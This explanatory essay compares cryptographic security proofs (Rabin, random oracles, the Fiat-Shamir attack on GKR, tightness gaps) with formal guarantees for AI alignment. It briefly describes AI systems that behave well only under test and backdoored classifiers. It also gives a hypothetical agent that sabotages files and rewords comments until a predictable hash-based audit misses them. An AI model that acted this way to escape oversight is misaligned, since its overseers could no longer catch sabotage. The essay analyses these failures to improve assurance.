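# What formal guarantees can and cannot deliver for AI alignment

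## What a security proof says, and why alignment researchers want one

A formal guarantee is a theorem that a system behaves safely if stated assumptions hold. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, and some alignment researchers would like formal guarantees to provide part of the assurance that now comes from testing. If a developer proves that an AI system is safe under certain assumptions, how much safer should people think it is?

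Cryptography, the study of keeping messages secret and authentic, has the longest experience with what formal guarantees can and cannot deliver. Since about 1980, cryptographers have published theorems showing that a scheme is secure if a particular problem is hard, an approach called provable security. Engineers built many of the schemes and attackers tried to break them, so the theorems can be compared with a practical record that alignment mostly lacks.

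### The parts of a security proof

For most of history, people considered a cipher secure until somebody broke it. *What Does Provable Security Mean for Cryptographic Schemes?*, in Communications of the ACM, points out that users may learn of a break too late. A security proof is an attempt to get assurance earlier.

A security proof starts with a definition of security, usually in the form of a game. For encryption, the adversary picks two messages of equal length. A challenger flips a coin to choose one, encrypts it and gives the adversary the result, and the adversary guesses which message it was. Blind guessing wins half the time. An adversary's advantage is the margin by which it beats blind guessing, and the scheme is secure if no adversary with feasible resources has more than a tiny advantage. This is stricter than requiring only that nobody can recover the whole message, a standard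 that a scheme could meet while leaking the amount on every payment order.

The adversary model specifies what the attacker can see, do and compute. In public-key encryption everyone has the encryption key, so the attacker can at least encrypt any message it chooses. A stronger model also lets it submit ciphertexts and see them decrypted, except the one it is trying to crack.

The next part is the hardness assumption, the unproved belief that nobody can solve a given problem with feasible effort. The classic example is factoring, the problem of finding the two primes whose product is a given large number n.

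The reduction, which ties these together, is a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve the hard problem. It works by using the imagined attacker as a subroutine in a program that solves that problem. People value reductions highly because the proof doesn't depend on how the attacker works, so a good reduction covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they fit the game.

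Out of the reduction comes a bound, a figure for how much effort a break must cost or how likely one can be.

### An encryption scheme as hard to break as factoring

*Digitalized Signatures and Public Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (Rabin, 1979) is still about the smallest complete example of a security proof. In the simplest form of its scheme, the owner of the key chooses two large primes p and q, keeps them secret and publishes their product n. To send a message m, written as a number, the sender squares it and transmits the remainder after dividing by n. Someone who knows p and q can quickly take square roots modulo n (working with remainders). The security question is whether anyone else can.

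Imagine a machine that can. Pick a random number k, square it, and give the machine only the remainder. It returns some r whose square leaves the same remainder. Every such remainder has four square roots: k, −k and two others. The machine cannot tell which of them produced its input, so half the time r is neither k nor −k, and then

(k − r)(k + r) = k² − r² ≡ 0 (mod n).

So n divides the product but neither of its factors. One of the secret primes must divide k − r, and Euclid's algorithm quickly finds it by computing the greatest common divisor of k − r and n.

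For example, if n = 77 and k = 10, the machine receives 23, the remainder when 10² = 100 is divided by 77. The four square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the machine answers 45, subtracting 10 gives 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. If it answers 10 or 67, we don't get a factor, and we try again with a new k.

If the machine needs F steps per answer, factoring n takes about 2F + 2 log₂ n steps on average. Rabin also covered a machine that succeeds on only one input in a thousand, in which case factoring takes about 2,000F steps. This guarantees that if factoring n takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, even that machine needs roughly 2⁸⁹. The older and better-known RSA scheme came with no such theorem. Breaking it is at most as hard as factoring and could be easier.

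The proof protects less than it seems to. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) pointed out that it measures an attacker's success on random numbers, whereas real messages are things like English sentences, which make up a vanishingly small share of all numbers. A machine that takes square roots only when the answer is an English sentence could read everyone's mail. But it would almost always fail on the square of a random number, and given the square of a sentence it would return that same sentence, so the proof's method of factoring would not work with it. They also objected that the theorem covers only the recovery of whole messages and leaves open whether an attacker can work out something useful about them.

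The proof's adversary model also leaves out an important attack. The key's legitimate owner can take square roots, and an attacker who persuades the owner to return roots of chosen numbers can use the procedure in the proof to recover p and q. Rabin recognized this danger in the signature version of the scheme, where the owner publishes square roots as signatures, and had the owner add a random suffix to each message and scramble the result before signing.

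### Why the result is conditional

All of this depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved. Goldwasser and Micali acknowledged that researchers in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, had failed to prove even a modest lower bound for the problems they most suspected of being hard. But mathematicians had failed for centuries to solve some problems in number theory, so the two assumed that those were hard. The evidence is still that people have tried and failed, as it was for the old ciphers, but many more people have worked on far fewer problems.

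The position in 2026 is similar. The P versus NP question asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In early December, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) called it the biggest open problem in mathematics and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. If the answer were yes, with algorithms fast enough to use, factoring would be easy and today's public-key encryption would no longer be secure. A proof that the answer is no would not establish that this encryption is secure. Factoring might still be easy, because nobody has shown that it is among the hardest problems in NP. Cryptography also needs problems that are hard in typical cases, while P versus NP concerns the worst cases.

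Hardness assumptions can also fail in practice. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm, so it does not establish that the hardness assumption for factoring has failed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the network company Cloudflare, who advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

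If factoring turned out to be easy, Rabin's 1979 proof would still be correct, but its guarantee would no longer provide any security. Cryptographers sometimes see a benefit in either outcome, since either the scheme is secure or somebody has learned something deep about a famous problem. In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) show their MIT students Silvio Micali's version of this view, "Either way, science wins." People whose messages could now be read might disagree.

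### From a definition to the standards

The main contribution of Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali's paper, first presented in 1982, was arguably a definition of secure encryption. The cryptographer Mihir Bellare remarks in Communications of the ACM's *Proofs Probable* that in 2,000 years of cryptography, people had never seriously asked what it means to break a system. Goldwasser and Micali proposed that encryption is secure if seeing an encrypted message doesn't help anyone efficiently work out anything about the original. No scheme that always encrypts the same message the same way can meet that standard, because an eavesdropper would notice repeats. So they made encryption random, with many possible encodings of each 0 and each 1, and proved that their scheme is secure if a certain problem related to factoring is hard.

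For a decade this remained mostly theory. The theorems were asymptotic, which means they described what happens as keys grow without limit, but real ciphers have fixed sizes. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, describes how he and Bellare arrived at IBM from MIT and found engineers relying on systems with no definition of security. One explanation of Kerberos, a widely used login system, was a play in which a designer proposes versions and a friend breaks each one, until the friend has no more objections.

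Their answer was concrete security, which gives engineers a guarantee in actual numbers for the sizes they use. They and Joe Kilian analysed CBC-MAC, a standard way of using a cipher to compute a short tag that shows a message is authentic. If an attacker sees tags for q messages, each m blocks long, under a cipher with b-bit blocks, its chance of forging a tag exceeds the insecurity of the cipher itself by at most 2m²q²/2ᵇ. For the modern cipher AES and a billion messages of one kilobyte, the excess is 2⁻⁵⁵, about one chance in 36 quadrillion.

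Between 2000 and 2006, Rogaway and colleagues worked out definitions for authenticated encryption, which protects both secrecy and authenticity. Standards bodies went on to adopt several schemes of this type, and TLS 1.3, the protocol behind secure web connections, allows only schemes of this type. Rogaway estimates that roughly half of academic work in cryptography now follows the provable-security approach.

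### The same form in alignment

An alignment theorem can take the same shape. If assumptions A₁ to Aₖ hold about the system, the people overseeing it and its environment, then with probability at least 1 − ε the system's behaviour meets specification S. The specification, a formal statement of what counts as safe or correct behaviour, does the job of the security game. The adversary might be a user trying to get forbidden help, a contractor who tampers with training, or the AI system itself. Sometimes the assumption is a hardness assumption borrowed from cryptography. More often it concerns how well a human judges or how accurately somebody has modelled the world. (The term "alignment theorem" also covers impossibility results, proofs that no system of some kind can meet the specification.)

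Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan propose applying the cryptographers' approach to machine learning nearly unchanged. Their motivating case is a model that scores 99% on a medical benchmark. That score is an average, so a patient can't tell from it whether the diagnosis from one particular file is right. They describe "self-proving" models, which answer a question and then convince a separate checking program that the answer is correct. The checker is meant to reject a wrong answer with high probability on every input, whatever the model does.

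Alignment researchers want more than tests partly because tests can't rule out rare failures. Ten thousand independent trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A system that acts a million times a day could therefore still fail about 300 times a day. Even that bound holds only if the trials resemble real use.

AI systems may not meet that requirement. A system that can recognise a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards, in which case running more of the same tests adds very little evidence. Tests may also miss deliberate sabotage. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan explain that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in an image classifier or similar network that no efficient tester will detect by querying it.

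Another reason to want guarantees is that some failures can't be undone. The trial and error in the Kerberos play is tolerable because the designer can always revise the design. If an advanced AI system did something catastrophic in its first serious use, there might be no chance to revise it, so advocates of guarantees want assurance before then. The most ambitious of them, who call their approach "guaranteed safe AI", want proofs about a system's effects on the world.

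These are good reasons to want a guarantee, but they are not evidence that anyone can get one. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan themselves list as one difficulty formalizing "doing what humans want" so that the definition survives a powerful system optimizing against it. Cryptographers took 2,000 years to define secrecy, which is a much narrower goal.

### Five places where a guarantee can fail

*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019), a survey by two of the approach's most persistent critics, groups the ways security proofs go wrong by which part of the proof is at fault. A slightly different grouping suits both cryptography and alignment.

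1. The assumption. The problem everyone thought hard turns out to be easy, or the human overseer is less reliable than the theorem requires.

2. The idealized model. To get a proof through, researchers often replace something messy with something clean. They may treat a hash function (a public scrambling procedure) as perfectly random, or treat the world an AI acts in as a tidy set of equations. An adversary model that leaves out what real attackers can do belongs here too.

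3. The size of the bound. A correct theorem can promise too little at the sizes people use. Put the older cipher DES, with its 64-bit blocks, into the CBC-MAC formula with the same billion messages, and the chance of forgery is "at most" a number above 1,000. Since no probability exceeds 1, that is no guarantee at all. An alignment result that holds only after unlimited training data has the same defect.

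4. The specification. The theorem holds and the property is the wrong one. A 1997 definition of encryption that Rogaway helped write covered privacy alone, while users commonly assumed that encryption also protected messages from tampering.

5. The match between the proof and the thing built. The ElGamal encryption scheme has a respectable proof. The OpenPGP email standard describes ElGamal loosely enough that programmers read it in incompatible ways, and the Communications of the ACM commentary on provable security describes attacks that exploit the mixture. (OpenPGP's ElGamal failed in the second place as well: an attacker who observes side effects of the computation, which the proof's adversary model ignores, can recover the decryption key.) In alignment the gap lies between an abstract agent on paper and a trained network running on real hardware.

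An error in the proof is different from these failures, because it means the proof never established a guarantee. Proof-checking software can help with such errors. But of the five failures above, only the weak bound can be found by reading the theorem and doing the arithmetic. Finding the others requires studying the hard problem, the deployed system or what its users need.

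## A hash function treated as perfectly random: the random oracle dispute

Since the 1990s, cryptographers have argued about the random oracle model, an idealized model that treats a hash function as perfectly random. A hash function takes an input of any length and computes a short, random-looking output, often 256 bits long. Anyone can run it, the same input always gives the same output, and changing one letter of the input gives a completely different output. Finding an input that produces a given output should be infeasible. SHA-256 and SHA-3 are widely used examples.

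Programmers often rely on a hash function as though its outputs had no pattern, but nobody has a formal definition that captures this assumption. *Random Oracles are Practical* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1993) suggested a way to prove schemes secure anyway. The designer imagines a world in which everyone, including attackers, can query a random oracle, which answers each new input with fresh random bits and each repeated input with its earlier answer. The designer proves the scheme secure in that world, then replaces the oracle with a real hash function.

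Bellare and Rogaway acknowledged that the last step is a heuristic, trusted from experience. A real hash function cannot be a random oracle because it has a short description. The code for SHA-256 fits on a page or two, while a table listing a truly random function with 256-bit inputs and outputs would take 2²⁶⁴ bits, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

In return, designers got proofs for schemes fast enough to use. The scheme that Goldwasser and Micali had proved secure encrypts one bit at a time, so with a 2,048-bit key a one-kilobyte message grows to two megabytes. One of the schemes in the 1993 paper adds 256 bytes to the same message.

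### How the oracle makes a proof possible

Digital signatures show what the oracle contributes. Anyone can compute an operation f such as RSA, but only the key's owner can undo it. The obvious way to sign a message m is to publish f⁻¹(m), which anyone can check by applying f, but these signatures are easy to forge. An attacker can pick any number σ and compute f(σ), and σ is then a valid signature on f(σ). This counts as a forgery even though the message f(σ) will be nonsense.

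The usual remedy is to hash the message first and publish f⁻¹(H(m)). Cryptographers call this a full-domain hash when the hash outputs cover the whole range of f. A forger who starts from σ now has to find a message whose hash is f(σ). The properties usually required of a hash function, such as the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same output, are not enough to prove the scheme secure, even though finding such a message seems hard.

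A random oracle allows a short proof. Suppose someone wants to use a program that forges signatures to compute f⁻¹(y) for a given y, a problem assumed to be hard. They run the forger and answer its oracle queries themselves. When it requests the hash of a message, they pick a random x and return f(x), which the forger can't distinguish from a random value. If it later requests a signature on that message, they return x, so they never need the secret key.

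They answer one randomly chosen question with y instead. The forger must ask for the hash of the message it forges, because otherwise it would have to guess a random value. If that message is the one that got y, the forged signature is f⁻¹(y), which solves the hard problem. With q questions this works about one time in q, and this loss matters when people choose key sizes.

The argument requires whoever runs the forger to see every input it hashes and to choose the outputs. Neither is possible with a real hash function, because a real forger runs SHA-256 on its own computer and the outputs of SHA-256 are already fixed. So, strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover any scheme that anyone can deploy. If f is hard to undo, the theorem does rule out every feasible attack that would also work against a random oracle. Such an attack only feeds inputs to the hash function and reads the outputs,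 without using the function's code or any pattern in its outputs. Bellare and Rogaway thought this guarantee was far better than trusting a protocol merely because nobody had broken it yet.

They attached two conditions. One was that the hash function must not have structure that an attacker can exploit, and MD5, a standard choice at the time, already failed it. From the MD5 hash of a secret text and the text's length, anyone can compute the hash of certain longer texts that begin with it. If a designer used the hash of a key followed by a message to prove the message's origin, an attacker could extend the message and compute the matching hash.

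The other condition was that the protocol must be "independent" of the hash function, a term they did not formally define. They warned that it is easy to construct unnatural protocols that refer to a particular hash function and fail when that function replaces the random oracle.

### Replacing the questioner with a hash

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found one of the most important uses of hash functions. Many cryptographic proofs are interactive. A prover commits to some information, a verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover answers it. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) compares this to a student who locks 100 homework answers in separate boxes before the professor picks ten at random to open. If half the answers are wrong, the chance that all ten are right is about 1 in 1,700.

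The check works only because the student locked the boxes before learning which ten would count. It also convinces only the professor, because onlookers might suspect that the two agreed on the numbers beforehand. That makes the method useless for a blockchain, where thousands of computers that don't trust each other need to check the same claim.

The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the verifier from the conversation:

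1. The prover produces its commitment, as before.
2. It hashes the commitment together with the statement it is proving, and uses the output as the challenge.
3. It answers that challenge.
4. It publishes everything. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the answers.

A prover who dislikes the challenge can alter the commitment and hash again, but the new challenge is also unpredictable. Cryptographers call repeating this "grinding." The dishonest student would need about 1,700 attempts, which a laptop could make in an instant, so real protocols make the chance of a lucky challenge much smaller. *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, by the cryptographer Matthew Green, gives an example in which one challenge out of 2²⁵⁶ lets a cheating prover pass, so an attacker who computes 2⁵⁰ hashes succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰⁶.

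In 1996 David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved that the transform is secure in the random oracle model. Designers of new proof systems now routinely analyse the interactive version and deploy the hashed one.

### Schemes that fail with every real hash function

In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998) raised the first serious objection to the model. They constructed signature and encryption schemes that are provably secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function.

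The signature scheme adds a trapdoor to a secure one. Before signing a message, the signer runs it as a program, with the message itself as input, and compares the output with the oracle's hash of the message. If the two match, the signer reveals the secret key. Otherwise, it signs normally.

This absurd rule is harmless with a random oracle, because the program's fixed output matches the oracle's random 256-bit answer with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. But if SHA-256 replaces the oracle, the attacker can submit the code of SHA-256 as the message. Running that code on the message gives the message's SHA-256 hash, which is the value the signer compares it with. The two match, so the signer reveals the key. Switching to a different hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can submit that function's code instead.

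A signer can't run arbitrary programs within a fixed time limit. To get around this, Canetti and colleagues had the attacker attach a short proof of the program's output, using a method from Silvio Micali, so the signer only has to check the proof.

They called their own schemes "unnatural" and did not suggest that any published scheme had the flaw. But they refuted a widely held belief that a proof in the random oracle model rules out structural flaws, so that any successful attack must exploit a weakness in the particular hash function. They also showed that someone could add a similar trapdoor to practically any scheme without invalidating its random oracle proof.

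The three disagreed about what the result implied and wrote separate conclusions. Ran Canetti judged the model a bad abstraction. He also pointed out that when a proof relies on a random oracle, somebody might break the real scheme without solving the hard problem it is based on, so Micali's "Either way, science wins" no longer applies. Oded Goldreich would keep the model as a sanity check for discarding bad designs, but thought that people misunderstood random-oracle proofs so badly that authors should leave them out of papers for the time being.

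Shai Halevi, by contrast, preferred standards built on schemes with random oracle proofs to standards built on schemes with no proof. He wanted to know why the method had worked so well, and he dismissed luck as an explanation. The success might be an illusion that future attacks would expose, though each year without such an attack made that less likely. Or the published schemes might share some feature, not yet identified, that made it safe to replace the random oracle with a real hash function.

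According to Green's *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)*, most practitioners agreed not to deploy schemes that do obviously stupid things, and kept deploying schemes with random oracle proofs for about another 28 years. When such protocols broke because of the hash function, it was almost always because the function had a plain defect, such as known collisions.

Koblitz and Menezes, though critics of provable security, defended the random oracle model. Their 2015 paper *The random oracle model*, a retrospective after two decades, argued that there was no evidence that needing a random oracle in a proof points to a real weakness in the protocol. It gave several examples in which designers who tried to avoid random oracles introduced weaknesses that the original protocols didn't have. This is a good argument against assuming that removing an idealization automatically improves security.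 But the evidence came from protocols in use by 2015, before blockchains came to depend on proofs about arbitrary programs.

### Proving a false statement in GKR

Blockchains are slow because thousands of computers check every transaction. To save work, an outside server can check a large batch and publish a short proof that it ran the checking program correctly. The systems that produce these proofs work for almost any program, and nearly all use Fiat–Shamir.

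In October 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency ether, was planning a bounty for attacks on Fiat–Shamir with a hash function called Poseidon. It asked the cryptographer Ron Rothblum to review the announcement. Quanta Magazine reports that Rothblum was startled that the foundation's cryptographers were unfamiliar with the old counterexamples, and that he began working with two of those cryptographers.

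*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) presents an attack on a proof system based on Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum (GKR), a standard, well-studied protocol that companies were already using. Researchers had also broken Fiat–Shamir in 2001, 2003 and 2019, but each of those attacks involved at least one contrived component.

In GKR the prover claims that some secret input makes a program output y. Suppose y is a pair of numbers (a, b). The protocol treats the pair as a straight line with height a at 0 and height b at 1. The verifier picks a random point r and computes the claimed line's height there. The rest of the protocol checks, layer by layer back through the computation, that the line for the program's true output has the same height at r. Two different lines cross at most once, so a false claim survives this step only if r is the crossing point. If the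 numbers come from a set of about 2¹²⁸, the chance of this is about 2⁻¹²⁸.

After Fiat–Shamir, r is the hash of the program's digest (a short fingerprint of its code), the claimed output and the prover's commitment to the secret input. The attackers wrote a program that computes this hash. It does the following:

1. It reads its secret input as the digest of some program.
2. It computes the commitment to that input, just as the prover would.
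3. It hashes the digest, the false output (0, 0) and the commitment, and calls the result γ.
4. It outputs the pair (γ, γ − 1).

The two numbers always differ by one, so this program can never output (0, 0). The cheating prover claims that it does, and supplies the program's own digest as the secret input. Then γ and r are hashes of the same things, so γ = r. The line for the true output has height γ − X at any point X, and the line for the false output is zero everywhere, so the two lines cross at X = r, the one point the verifier examines. The prover can follow the protocol honestly from there, and the verifier always accepts the false statement.

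For example, suppose we work modulo 101 and the hash is 37. The program outputs (37, 36), and its line has height 37 − X. The challenge is also 37, and the line's height at that point is 0, as the false claim requires.

The prover supplies the digest as an input because writing it into the program would change the program, and therefore the digest and the challenge. The attacker is again using the 1998 technique of feeding a procedure its own description.

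A lie about a program that exists only to compute a hash would not make anyone rich. The second attack in the paper is more worrying. Take any program, such as one that checks payments, and any false result. Khovratovich and colleagues showed how to rewrite the program so that it computes exactly the same function and yet has an accepted proof of the false result. (The secret input has to be long enough to hold a digest, which is a minor restriction.)

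The rewritten program computes the true output y and also contains the false one, y*. It returns (p − q)(y − y*) + y*, where p = γ and q = γ − 1. Since p − q is always 1, the result is always y. The cheating prover pretends that p and q are both 0, which would make the result y*. Here too, γ is chosen so that the real and pretended values agree at the point the verifier checks.

Green rightly points out that running a malicious program was already unsafe, since a proof system will certify an ordinary backdoor along with the rest of the code. But an ordinary backdoor makes the program give a wrong answer on some input, so perfect testing would find it. The rewritten program gives the right answer on every input, so even a formal proof that it computes the intended function would not protect the people relying on it. Somebody would have to inspect how it computes the function, and obfuscation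 could make that very difficult.

### Who was exposed, and what changed

To use the main attacks, an attacker must get the verifier to accept a program the attacker wrote or altered. The attacker must also know the settings of the hash function and the commitment scheme, and the system must allow programs with enough successive layers of computation to run both. An outsider who can only supply inputs to an honest program of a fixed, simple kind doesn't meet these conditions. The paper also sketches attacks on general-purpose programs that run whatever code they receive as input, but these need either an enormous number of layers or extra assumptions about the commitment scheme.

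Khovratovich and colleagues singled out one deployed system, Expander, from the company Polyhedra. They told the company before publishing, and it quickly released a patch based on their suggestions. They didn't think their attack applied to the very simple, standard computations for which some systems use GKR. The signature schemes for which Fiat and Shamir designed their transform also differ, because they prove one specific kind of statement and don't let an attacker supply a program. Some other proof systems make the prover commit to every step of the computation, which removes a feature that the attack exploits. The researchers cautioned that the lack of a known attack on those systems does not make them secure.

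As a defence, they suggested making sure that the programs being proved can't compute the hash, either by making the hash deeper or by limiting the programs' depth. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, considered this highly impractical, because engineers design hash functions to be simple and proof systems to handle large programs.

Arnon and Yogev proposed adding a puzzle. The prover hashes its commitment to get the puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the commitment and the solution together to get the challenge. The verifier receives the solution and can check it quickly. A malicious program would have to solve the puzzle internally, which takes more work than the program can do. The prover can't include the solution in the program's secret input, because the puzzle depends on the commitment to that input. Arnon and Yogev explain how this blocks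 the known attack on GKR, but their security proof covers only protocols with three messages, and GKR has many more.

Experts disagree about how much danger remains. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University told Quanta Magazine that ordinary programming errors in Fiat–Shamir were a greater near-term worry, since people are unlikely to choose a program containing the malicious part when more efficient ones exist. Canetti pointed out that programmers constantly modify code to run on different systems, which gives an attacker chances to insert malicious code. Eylon Yogev thought thieves could easily use the attack to steal money. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the vulnerable situations still highly contrived and did not expect practical attacks to follow. Schneier and Thaler are probably right about systems where a few careful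 people write the only program, but their reassurance is much weaker where strangers can submit their own.

### Where the old proof stopped applying

Arnon and Yogev trace the failure to a step in the standard proof, which fixes an interactive protocol before introducing the random oracle. In the proof, the program being verified therefore has no access to the oracle, but a real hash function is a small piece of code that anyone can copy into a program.

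Honest programs can contain the hash function too. A server can combine a thousand proofs into one by running a program that checks them all and then proving that it ran that program. Checking a Fiat–Shamir proof means recomputing its hashes, so the program has to include the hash function's code. A random oracle has no code to include, so the random oracle model can't represent this common arrangement.

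The heuristic held for decades in ordinary uses, such as signatures, where the statement being proved doesn't involve the hash function. It failed when the protocol let an attacker choose a statement that could compute the hash. Bellare and Rogaway's independence condition had ruled this out in 1993. GKR's designers didn't violate the condition, since their protocol doesn't refer to a particular hash function, but it accepts programs that do. Of Halevi's three explanations, the most plausible now seems to be that the successful schemes have some feature nobody has identified, and independence is a good candidate for it. But designers have no general test for checking in advance whether a complicated system has it.

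An alignment theorem could rest on a similar hidden assumption. Suppose a developer proves that an AI agent that sabotages twenty files will almost certainly get caught, because auditors read each file independently with probability one half, so the agent would escape only about once in a million times. But if software picks the files by hashing the agent's own submission, and the agent can run the hash, it can keep rewording harmless comments until the audit misses all twenty files, which would take about a million tries. The probability calculation is correct for random audits but doesn't apply to audits the agent can predict.

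Since the attack, *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) has examined the limitations of Fiat–Shamir for R1CS, a common format for writing computations as equations. More encouragingly, *Micali’s SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025) shows that no single attack works against every choice of components in the framework for short proofs that Canetti and colleagues borrowed from Micali. This leaves open whether any particular choice is secure. Other researchers have used standard hardness assumptions to prove Fiat–Shamir secure without a random oracle for limited kinds of protocol, but most of these constructions are too inefficient for practical use.

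Some authors now state the gap explicitly. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) uses proof-checking software to verify central parts of an argument that GKR is sound when used to update a tree of hashes. It excludes Fiat–Shamir from its analysis, citing the 2025 attack as the reason for caution, and says it has not established whether the challenges in the running system are uniform and independent.

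## When a proof is correct but its numbers are weak: the tightness problem

A security proof can be correct and still guarantee too little to be useful. In the proof for full-domain hash signatures, for example, a forger that makes q hash queries yields a solution to the hard problem only about one time in q. Cryptographers call a reduction with a large loss like this loose, and one with little loss tight.

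To measure the loss, suppose an attacker breaks the scheme in time T with probability ε, so that each success costs T/ε on average. The reduction uses this attacker to solve the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′, at an average cost of T′/ε′. The tightness gap is the cost of solving the hard problem this way divided by the cost of breaking the scheme:

(T′/ε′) / (T/ε) = (T′ε)/(Tε′).

Rabin's encryption scheme has a gap of about 2, because factoring takes about two answers from the machine that finds square roots. If the gap were 2⁴⁰ and the hard problem took 2⁸⁰ steps, the theorem would guarantee only that breaking the scheme takes at least 2⁴⁰ steps, and a laptop can run that many in under an hour.

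### Several bounds for one signature scheme

Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, worked out the loss for full-domain hash signatures that use RSA. If an attacker can invert RSA with probability at most ε′, a forger with about the same running time succeeds with probability at most (q_hash + q_sig) · ε′, where q_hash is the number of hashes the forger computes and q_sig is the number of genuine signatures it sees. They considered it reasonable to allow 2⁶⁰ hashes and 2³⁰ signatures.

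Suppose the chance of inverting RSA is at most 2⁻⁸⁰, about one in 10²⁴. The theorem then limits the chance of a forgery to 2⁻⁸⁰ × 2⁶⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Bellare and Rogaway's example started from 2⁻⁶¹, which gave a limit of one half.

Most of the loss comes from guessing which hash query should get the challenge y. *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* (Coron, 2000) showed that the reduction can put y into many answers instead. For each message it picks a random r. With probability p it returns f(r), so it can sign the message with r. Otherwise it returns y · f(r), which looks just as random. It can't sign that message, but a forged signature σ on it would reveal the solution, because RSA preserves multiplication, so σ/r = f⁻¹(y).

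The reduction succeeds if it can sign every message the forger asks it to sign but can't sign the message whose signature the forger forges. This happens with probability p^q_sig · (1 − p), which is highest when p = 1 − 1/(q_sig + 1). If the forger requests 100 signatures, the best p is 100/101 and the reduction succeeds about once in 273 forgeries, however many hashes the forger computes.

In general the loss is about 2.7 × q_sig. With 2³⁰ signatures, the upper bound on the probability of forgery falls from 2⁻²⁰ to about 2⁻⁴⁹ (2⁻⁵⁰ without the factor of 2.7). As Coron pointed out, a signer can also limit how many messages it signs, but nobody can stop an attacker from computing hashes.

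Both proofs are correct. Zanella-Béguelin, Grégoire and colleagues (2009) checked them with proof-checking software in *Formally Certifying the Security of Digital Signature Schemes*. The signature scheme didn't change between 1996 and 2000, so a factor of about 400 million in the original loss came entirely from how Bellare and Rogaway constructed their proof.

The remaining factor of 2³⁰ looked permanent after Coron published a proof in 2002 that no reduction could avoid it. Kakvi and Kiltz found a flaw in that proof in *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited* (2012). The proof assumed that every message has exactly one valid signature. This is true for a genuine RSA key, but the reduction can give the forger a fake key under which each message has several.

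Kakvi and Kiltz built a tight proof on such fake keys. It relies on the Φ-Hiding assumption, which implies that nobody can feasibly distinguish the fake keys from real ones. The reduction has one valid signature for each message. The forger can't tell which one that is, so it will often produce a different one. The reduction then has two signatures for the same message, which is infeasible to achieve under the assumption.

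The improvement relies on Φ-Hiding, a stronger assumption than the difficulty of inverting RSA. When Kakvi and Kiltz wrote, however, nobody knew how to break Φ-Hiding at the relevant sizes without first factoring the modulus.

Kakvi and Kiltz cite earlier work that also gets a tight proof from the ordinary RSA assumption by having the signer add a single random bit to each message before hashing it. The reduction can then prepare every message so that it can produce the signature for one value of the bit and use a forgery for the other. A forger picks the useful value about half the time. Adding one random bit can hardly make signatures a billion times harder to forge, so the loss in the proof without the bit probably doesn't reflect a real weakness, and no known attack exploits it.

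### A gap that attackers can use

Other gaps are real, including one that affects message authentication codes (MACs) such as CBC-MAC, which compute each tag with a secret key. The standard security definition covers an attacker who targets one key, but a service with n users has n keys, and an attacker may be content to forge messages from any one user.

The obvious proof for n users starts with an attacker who can forge a message from one of them. The reduction uses this attacker to forge a tag under a single unknown key. It assigns that key to a randomly chosen user and makes up the keys of all the others. The reduction succeeds if the attacker forges a message from the chosen user, which happens one time in n, so the tightness gap is n.

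The guess looks just like the one in the signature proof, and a designer might expect somebody to remove it eventually. But Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar (2011), in *Another Look at Tightness*, found that attackers can exploit this gap. Menezes (2012), in *Another Look at Provable Security*, gave an example with 80-bit keys, 80-bit tags and 2²⁰ users, which is about a million. The attacker does the following:

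1. It obtains every user's tag on the same message.
2. It computes the tag of that message under 2⁶⁰ keys of its own choosing.
3. It looks for a tag that appears in both lists. A match suggests that the attacker has found that user's key, and the attacker can then forge messages from that user.

There are 2⁸⁰ ways to pair a trial key with a user, and each trial key has a 1 in 2⁸⁰ chance of being that user's key, so the attacker can expect about one success. At a trillion tags per second, the search takes about 13 days. Trying all 2⁸⁰ keys against a single user would take about 38,000 years. If the attacker does the 2⁶⁰ steps of work in advance and stores 2⁴⁰ entries, it can later find one of the keys in 2⁴⁰ steps.

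Similar attacks work on a network authentication protocol by Canetti and Hugo Krawczyk and on SIV, an authenticated encryption scheme by Rogaway and Thomas Shrimpton. Not every system with a million users is in danger, because with 128-bit keys the same search would take about 2¹⁰⁸ steps, which is still infeasible.

A simple defence is to include a string unique to each session in the message before computing the tag. The attacker can then no longer compare one computation with a million users' tags. But the proof for the repaired scheme has the same gap of n. As Menezes observed, the two schemes differ little from the standpoint of provable security, although only one resists the attack. A designer therefore can't tell from the size of a gap whether it is dangerous.

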